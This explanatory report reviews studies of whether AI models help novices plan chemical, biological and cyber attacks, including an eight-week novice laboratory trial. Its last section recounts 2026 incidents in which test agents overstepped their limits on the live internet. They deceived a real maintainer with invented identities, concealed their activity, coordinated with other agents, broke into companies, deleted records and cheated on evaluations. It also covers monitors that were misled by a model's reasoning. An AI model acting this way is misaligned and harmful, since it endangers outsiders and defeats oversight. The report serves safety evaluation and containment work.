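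Ten people, mostly without scientific training, answered all the multiple-choice and short-answer questions over two months, alternating between using models and working without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding or design task, either with or without models.

The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants could compare answers from several. The control group could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. These models date from 2025, so current models can probably contribute more than the results suggest.

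Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure compares odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were right about 3.5 times as often.

The VCT score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. Under the same five-statement assumption as before, that is equivalent to judging 77% of individual statements correctly instead of 55%. The gain is still large, but much of the fivefold increase comes from the all-or-nothing marking.

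The 13-hour design task was the only task set on which models didn't help. People without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks may come from finding the right source. Only about 15 people attempted this task, and the researchers accidentally left part of the question out of the instructions.

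### Comparisons with experts and with models alone

Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. On the VCT, they scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2%. But experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90. The sample was also small, with two people answering each of 60 questions. If one of each pair had models, the novices' true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 40%. The study is therefore good evidence that models helped these novices, but not that the novices had surpassed experts.

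The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and novices using them scored 25%. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 28%, higher than the 21% scored by the best model alone.

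### What the study shows about refusals

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining the information despite safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly limit dangerous use. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because 89.6% is the share of participants whose written comments a language model labelled as showing no sign of difficulty. Someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble.

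The labels also look unreliable. The labelling model flagged comments as mentioning a model's refusal for 25% of participants with models and 22% of the control group, who had no models. Most of the tasks were science questions, which a model might reasonably answer even if it would refuse to help build a weapon. When the researchers gave the 13-hour design task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the requests.

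### Amazon's threshold study

Attack plans, unlike question sets, have no right answers, so studies of them need graders and a rule for deciding when better grades amount to danger. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set such a rule and tested it in a study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon's responsible-AI team ran the study with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, using an unnamed Amazon model that had not yet been released.

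The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part, each counted as a "red team". (The group sizes in the results table add up to 531.) For most weapon types, participants had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. Each person received a fictional attacker's profile, a target and a budget, then wrote a plan. The plan had to aim for at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which concerned stealing and smuggling material.

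The paper describes the design as a three-arm randomised trial:

| Group | Day 1, six hours | Day 2, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with internet search | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with internet search | Did not take part |
| Model only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

This allows two comparisons. Generative uplift is the improvement when people write a plan from scratch with the model. The researchers measured it by comparing the model-only group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people use the model to revise an existing plan. They measured it by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its own first-day plans.

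The revisionist comparison has a flaw similar to the one in Meta's hacking study. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come from the four extra hours. A fourth group that spent the second day revising with only internet search would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

In Reflection's much smaller trial, 20 participants wrote plans with one of two models. There was no internet-only group, so the trial compares the models but doesn't measure uplift.

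### When uplift counts as material

Amazon's 67 specialists did not know which plans had involved the model. At least two technical and two operational experts scored every plan, and another expert joined if they disagreed widely. Technical experts scored each step's accuracy, completeness and chance of success, assuming the earlier steps had worked. Operational experts judged whether the attacker could carry out each step and escape detection. Both groups also estimated each plan's overall chance of success.

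Under the main criterion, uplift is material if the model improves the average of any one of these scores by at least 10% of the scale (10 points on a scale from 0% to 100%) and the improvement is statistically significant. Both conditions must hold for generative and for revisionist uplift. The significance tests compare the rankings of scores, and a Bonferroni correction makes the significance level stricter as the number of scores increases. With 20 comparisons, for example, each would have to be significant at the 0.25% level instead of the usual 5%.

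These requirements reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a real danger, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the opposite priority. A model that greatly improved plans written from scratch but did not help with revision would fail the main criterion, though an attacker might need only the first kind of help. The groups were also fairly small once divided by weapon type. With about 45 people in the model-only group and 90 in the comparison group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the correction raises that minimum further.

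Gupta and colleagues also applied supporting criteria. At least 10% of the instruction had to reach the level of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The graders' estimates of success had to exceed the thresholds shown in brackets in the table, which are based mainly on how often real plots had succeeded.

| Weapon type | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
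|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not scored |

How often a model gives expert-level instruction is a poor measure of uplift. The model gave such instruction about equally often for the chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological plans met the main criterion. Participants with internet search may already have been able to find much of what they needed for the chemical plans.

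The radiological result is less clear than it appears in the table. The rule requires both kinds of uplift, but the paper's discussion stresses generative uplift and doesn't describe a similar gain from revision. Technical experts also gave the revised radiological plans average odds of delivery of 17%, compared with 28% for those written with the model from scratch.

Amazon's team responded by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating the filter for harmful content. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

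### From a better answer to a more capable attacker

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for assessments with clear controls and realistic conditions. The studies by Zhang's and Gupta's teams were much better controlled than they were realistic, since nobody had to carry out a plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory.

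A layperson may lack the manual skill to act on good advice, as the forum post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* points out. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, because virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They say settling the question would require at least laboratory trials, such as the Active Site trial with 153 novices, which found no significant uplift on its main measure.

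Materials and equipment are another obstacle. Virologists cited by Ho and Berg say suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, although many people already have access to one. The Amazon graders judged whether participants could plausibly obtain what their plans required, but no participant had to place an order that a supplier might refuse or report.

A plan can also improve a great deal and still fail. In an Anthropic trial described in *Section 2*, the work of participants using Claude Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Even one critical failure could stop a real attempt. Novices may also struggle to find their own mistakes. In Zhang's study, participants with model access who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Real attackers, however, could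 learn from failed attempts, which a written test doesn't allow.

Graders' estimates of success are also uncertain. For Amazon's biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which was below the 4% threshold, though the higher figure was far above it.

The technical experts' estimates for chemical plans also look too high. The experts gave delivery and mass casualties the same 11% chance, which implies that almost every attack carried out would cause at least 100 casualties. In the historical data behind the thresholds, only 11 of the 214 chemical plots that led to an attack (5%) caused that many. Unlike many real attackers, the fictional ones were aiming for mass casualties at a crowded event, but that may not explain so large a difference.

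Writing style may affect grades too. In Zhang's study, answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average, after adjustment. Length doesn't matter when answers are marked against a key, but it might sway a person scoring a plan for completeness. Amazon's organisers removed direct references to the model and told graders not to mark down plans merely for using bullet points. Graders might still have recognised the model's style, and the paper doesn't report asking them to guess which plans were written with its help.

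It also matters whether the answers are already public. RAND, which used no classified information, found that most of the worrying material its models produced was easy to find online. But public information helps only people who can find and understand it. In Zhang's study, the control group's scores barely improved over time, so a little more searching would probably not have closed the gap between the groups. An attacker with months to read might close more of it, but none of these studies tested that.

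Developers still have to make decisions based on this evidence. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

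## The Active Site trial: novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had AI models to help them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did not significantly increase the number of people who completed the core tasks, though there were signs of a smaller benefit. Unlike the written studies, the trial tested whether a person can turn a model's advice into physical results.

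### How the trial worked

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than the general public. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

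The trial had five tasks. Three formed the core sequence: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, materials and equipment to use. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could repeat a task as often as they liked.

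The materials were low-risk and the virus doesn't cause disease. The researchers chose tasks that didn't build on each other biologically, so nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. Safety officers watched the work but gave no technical help. An institutional review board and a biosafety committee approved the trial, and outside experts assessed the risks of publishing it.

The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began and their statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. Two coordinators mixed the groups' samples together, so the staff testing them didn't know which participants had used a model. The team lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial ended, but because of this blinding, nobody could choose a threshold to favour one group.

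### Few people finished

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The absolute uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +7. The models may have helped or hindered slightly, but they are very unlikely to have produced the 22-point increase the researchers assumed when planning the trial.

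The researchers had expected 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with models to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Detecting that reliably would take more than 400 people per group.

Active Site gives the success rates for each task:

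| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the P value was 0.059, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The test was one-sided, which means it looked only for a benefit and was easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, with a P value of 0.025. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction, like the one in Amazon's study, would require a P value below 0.0125. The models probably did help with cell culture, but the trial doesn't establish that they did.

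Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, and more people in the group with models reached that stage. This accounts for nearly half of the six-point gap in virus production. Among those who reached it, about 26% of people with models and 21% of people without them succeeded.

### Pooling the tasks after the fact

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main comparison provides very little information. After seeing this, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all 765 results, one for each person on each of the five tasks. They assumed that participants differed in skill and that AI's effects on the different tasks were related but not identical, so the estimate for each task draws partly on the results for the others.

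With this method, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. They estimate a probability of about 86% that AI access helps at all.

The method gives a ratio of 1.3 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The positive estimate comes from people's results on individual tasks, especially cell culture. Relying on those results is reasonable if AI helps with different laboratory tasks to a similar degree, but the trial gives reason to doubt that it does. Participants got good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Five tasks are also too few to show how much AI's effect varies between tasks.

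Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can bias it by keeping the version they like best. The team tried four versions and chose between them by how well they predicted data held back from the calculation. They reported that all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which makes deliberate or accidental selection less of a worry. The estimate of 1.4 is best treated as a plausible guess. The upper limit of 2.6 is more useful because it is well below the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as the smallest effect a trial might need to detect. That limit applies only to novices like these using mid-2025 models.

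### Progress through the steps

Whole-task results don't show partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in molecular cloning. The researchers estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

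The group with models led on 21 of 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because participants had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. If AI only led to a few more people starting a task, that group could lead at every later step without any further help. More people in the group with models did start the tasks. AI similarly helped the novice hackers in RAND's study most with the first questions in each chain.

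The researchers had also preregistered one halfway milestone for each task. The group with models did better on all of them except the one for virus production.

### How participants used the models

The safety classifiers, which block harmful requests and answers, were off, so they can't explain why so few people finished. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models from the start, and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks.

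Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a photograph. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

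Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Someone whose cells keep dying will probably ask more questions, so better use of AI could still make a difference. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from heavier use.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the low success rates is that novices lack tacit knowledge. If that were the only reason, a model with better answers might not help much. A second possible explanation is that the models often gave incorrect advice, which researchers from SecureBio and RAND reported in November 2026 after analysing the participants' conversations and notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

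In the planning stage of the cloning task, participants chose materials and a method using only a computer. Sixty participants with access to models got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, and only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory work. But many had also requested wrong materials, and according to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt.

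The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, not 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, about twice the actual 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. The trial could therefore show more uplift if it were repeated today, even if novices are just as clumsy. However, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the new models' advice, not whether novices could follow it.

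In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue that people rely too much on inexperience as a protection. They write that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues call that rate much higher than anticipated, although their sample-size calculation assumed 53%. But only 12% of the group succeeded at virus production, even with a fully equipped laboratory.

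### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. As Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report, most expected more success in both groups and a clear benefit from AI. These are the median predictions for the share of people completing all three core tasks:

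| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups of forecasters could be partly chance.

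The surprising result had a modest effect on the forecasters' views of risk. They estimated the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also predicted that 7% of people with models would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts predate the finding that bad advice had held many participants back. If a new trial found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. This fivefold uplift would roughly double their estimate of the risk, which makes sense if other obstacles, such as obtaining materials, remain.

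### The Los Alamos pilot and later trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The results were more favourable to AI help, but there was too little data to rely on. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five had the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1.

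On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap as large as the first-attempt one would still arise about half the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

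In preparatory sessions, the researchers watched people use a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Participants found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, which should focus on how AI helps people. Observation can explain a failure, as the later analysis of the Active Site notebooks did. But a study without enough participants can't show whether AI caused the people using it to do better.

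They also recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any benefit stands out. The risk is that almost nobody will finish with AI either, as happened in the Active Site trial. Their other suggestion, to split the procedure into parts that everyone can attempt even after failing an earlier one, would have let all 153 people try virus production.

Nobody seems to have published results from a comparable trial with 2026 models. Reflection's trial covered only written plans, but the company says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

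### Novices or experts

Some critics think trials of novices measure the wrong thing, because experts should benefit from a better model first. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If developers strengthen safeguards only after novices succeed, people with more skill may already have had dangerous help for some time. Past attackers also had training. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo with graduate degrees in science worked on its weapons, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher. The critics worry most about people who have some expertise but lack one piece of knowledge that a model might supply.

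The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a huge scale if given the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. A would-be attacker with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to produce the same expected number of successful attacks.

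That ratio is more plausible than it looks, because a novice's chance of making a biological weapon may be close to zero. The argument from numbers becomes strong only once a model gives novices a realistic chance, which trials like this one are meant to detect. Until then, the critics are probably right that trials with more skilled people would give an earlier warning. A developer worried about both novices and skilled people needs both kinds of trial, because they measure different things.

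Trials with experts are harder to run. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, writes in a post for METR that experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ greatly in ability. One solution is for each expert to do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, with half of them using the model first. Each expert's results can then be compared with each other, and varying the order separates the effect of AI from that of practice, which Meta's hacking study could not do.

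AI research offers a possible template. In the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. All participants had a model, so the pilot measures the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the uplift over working without AI.

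AI may help less with laboratory work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the lab.

### What such a trial costs

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In the post for METR, Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and argues that money is not the main obstacle. Finding people who can run such a trial is harder, since this one took four people more than a year. Detecting a modest effect would require 400 or more people per group, which would cost about $10 million at the same cost per participant, though the actual total would be lower because most of the costs are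 fixed.

Timing is a worse problem, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Benchmarks can be run in that time, but they are most reassuring when models score below experts, and leading models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks.

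Righetti therefore proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, on a schedule not tied to individual model releases. Each trial could cover several models and show whether the benchmarks used between trials still predict what people can do. Letting participants use an extra model would cost little, but measuring each model's effect separately would require more groups of participants.

This schedule means accepting some risk between trials. Righetti considers that tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten a model's safeguards later. Because safeguards can take months to develop, Righetti recommends that companies build them before a trial shows they are needed. The proposal does not suit open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw.

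## When tests reached real people: the incidents of 2026

Active Site used a harmless virus, so a mistake in its laboratory could not have hurt anyone outside. Tests of hacking agents need a different kind of containment, because an agent that can reach the internet can also reach people who have nothing to do with the test. This happened during an AISI test in July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents the same month.

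### What happened at AISI

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Agents built on seven models made 122 attempts to find a protected piece of data. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose software anyone can use and propose changes to. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour.

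AISI then reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent harmful messages and files to other people, and tried to plant instructions that other AI systems might follow.

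The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Misconduct in one run therefore made misconduct in later runs easier. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but that calculation does not hold here, and the figures are weak evidence of how often either model would behave this way elsewhere.

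### Why the test allowed it

No agent broke out of AISI's test environment. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. This may have encouraged it to look outside those limits, but agents also acted out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed. The instructions did not tell agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. No system monitored the runs in real time, so AISI learned of the problem from general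 security alerts after the agent had acted.

UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had a warning by 21 July, when it reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Another came the same day, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The first unsanctioned actions at AISI came four days later, which was too little time to redesign a cyber range but enough to switch off an internet connection.

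### Did the agent know its targets were real?

In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" and described them as part of the exercise. AISI researchers tested whether this was a reasonable mistake and reported the results in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

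Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some trials, they let the model continue from the edited summary while another program simulated the outside world's responses, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

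With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction had a much larger effect than the facts about who would be harmed, but a test that relied on that instruction would still be unsafe.

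Five other models also often continued attacks that they said would harm real people. For some of them, this result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, which many human developers use. In about a third, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although it really was 2026.

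Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended partly on which ones would let it finish the task. They note that every clearly invalid argument favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the maintainer was real and mistakes from any cause would mostly favour that view. Their better evidence is that Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models. Repeating the experiment with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model also makes mistakes that would require it to stop.

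The analysis relies on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reveal what drove its behaviour. The answers also shifted during the task. In the runs with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence didn't support this. There may have been no single moment when the agent "knew" whether the maintainer was real.

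The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. Each challenge began with an account of earlier failed attempts, which probably raised the rates. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking was easier.

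Anthropic's newer models did much better, but they also recognised more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the better behaviour was due to the models recognising the test.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

AISI's agents had open internet access, whereas OpenAI had tried to block its agents' access. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during the ExploitGym test of hacking skill. The agents exploited a zero-day in the service that supplied their software packages and reached the internet through that service. They then searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

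OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, describes earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant this behavior was. OpenAI repaired the system and restarted the tests, and agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

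ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. Many kept attacking Hugging Face anyway because they had read that the scoring program also checked how an answer was found, although OpenAI's version did not.

An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI restricted access to it, delayed some training runs, and tightened isolation and monitoring.

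OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records. The oldest incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August.

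Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. After experiments similar to AISI's, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and said it should not have relied solely on Claude's stated beliefs. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, but weaker evidence made little difference.

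| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Granted on purpose | Blocked, but agents found a way through | Left open by mistake |
| How the organisation found out | Security alert during the test | Security alert, after Hugging Face had detected the break-in | Search of old records |
| Known effect on outsiders | Deception attempts, no harm found | Break-in, with some private data taken | Several break-ins, with records deleted in one case |

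Anthropic says its own incidents involved no concealment and no cooperation between agents. AISI's involved both, yet apparently did the least damage. The harm an incident causes is therefore a poor measure of how badly the agent behaved, because harm also depends on whom the agent reaches.

### What the organisations changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume after changes made with the NCSC's support. Evaluators must now justify giving agents internet access, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach. Monitoring during a run is meant to flag or block actions outside the task. In its August report, AISI had also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way.

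Anthropic also paused its cyber tests and set conditions for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks them to isolate tests from the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation and confirm that the tasks are solvable. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test.

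The prompt should state limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of claims ("you do not have internet access"). If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to conclude that the internet it has found is fake.

Monitors that review a model's reasoning have a related weakness, because the reasoning can mislead them. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of three of its incidents, one that reviewed the reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that compares network traffic with a list of permitted targets can't be misled in this way, and it was unusual traffic that alerted AISI's staff.

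### Realism against containment

An agent tested without internet access, as on AISI's later Zero Energy range, may look less capable than it would be when used by criminals, who can give it that access. But agents often need only part of the internet. AISI had given its agents access so that they could download tools, which evaluators can instead supply from a controlled store. OpenAI had done roughly that, and its agents escaped through the store. Any connection that makes a test more realistic also gives the agent something to attack, so evaluators need further barriers behind it.

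Evaluators could test deception safely by simulating the people as well. But an agent that often meets simulated people has more reason to assume the next one is simulated too, which makes its behaviour towards them harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models also said this during the real incidents.

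Monitoring can also distort the results. If a monitor ends a run when the agent leaves the permitted scope, the evaluators record a failure, even if the agent would have succeeded. Reporting such runs separately would avoid counting them as evidence that the model lacks the skill.

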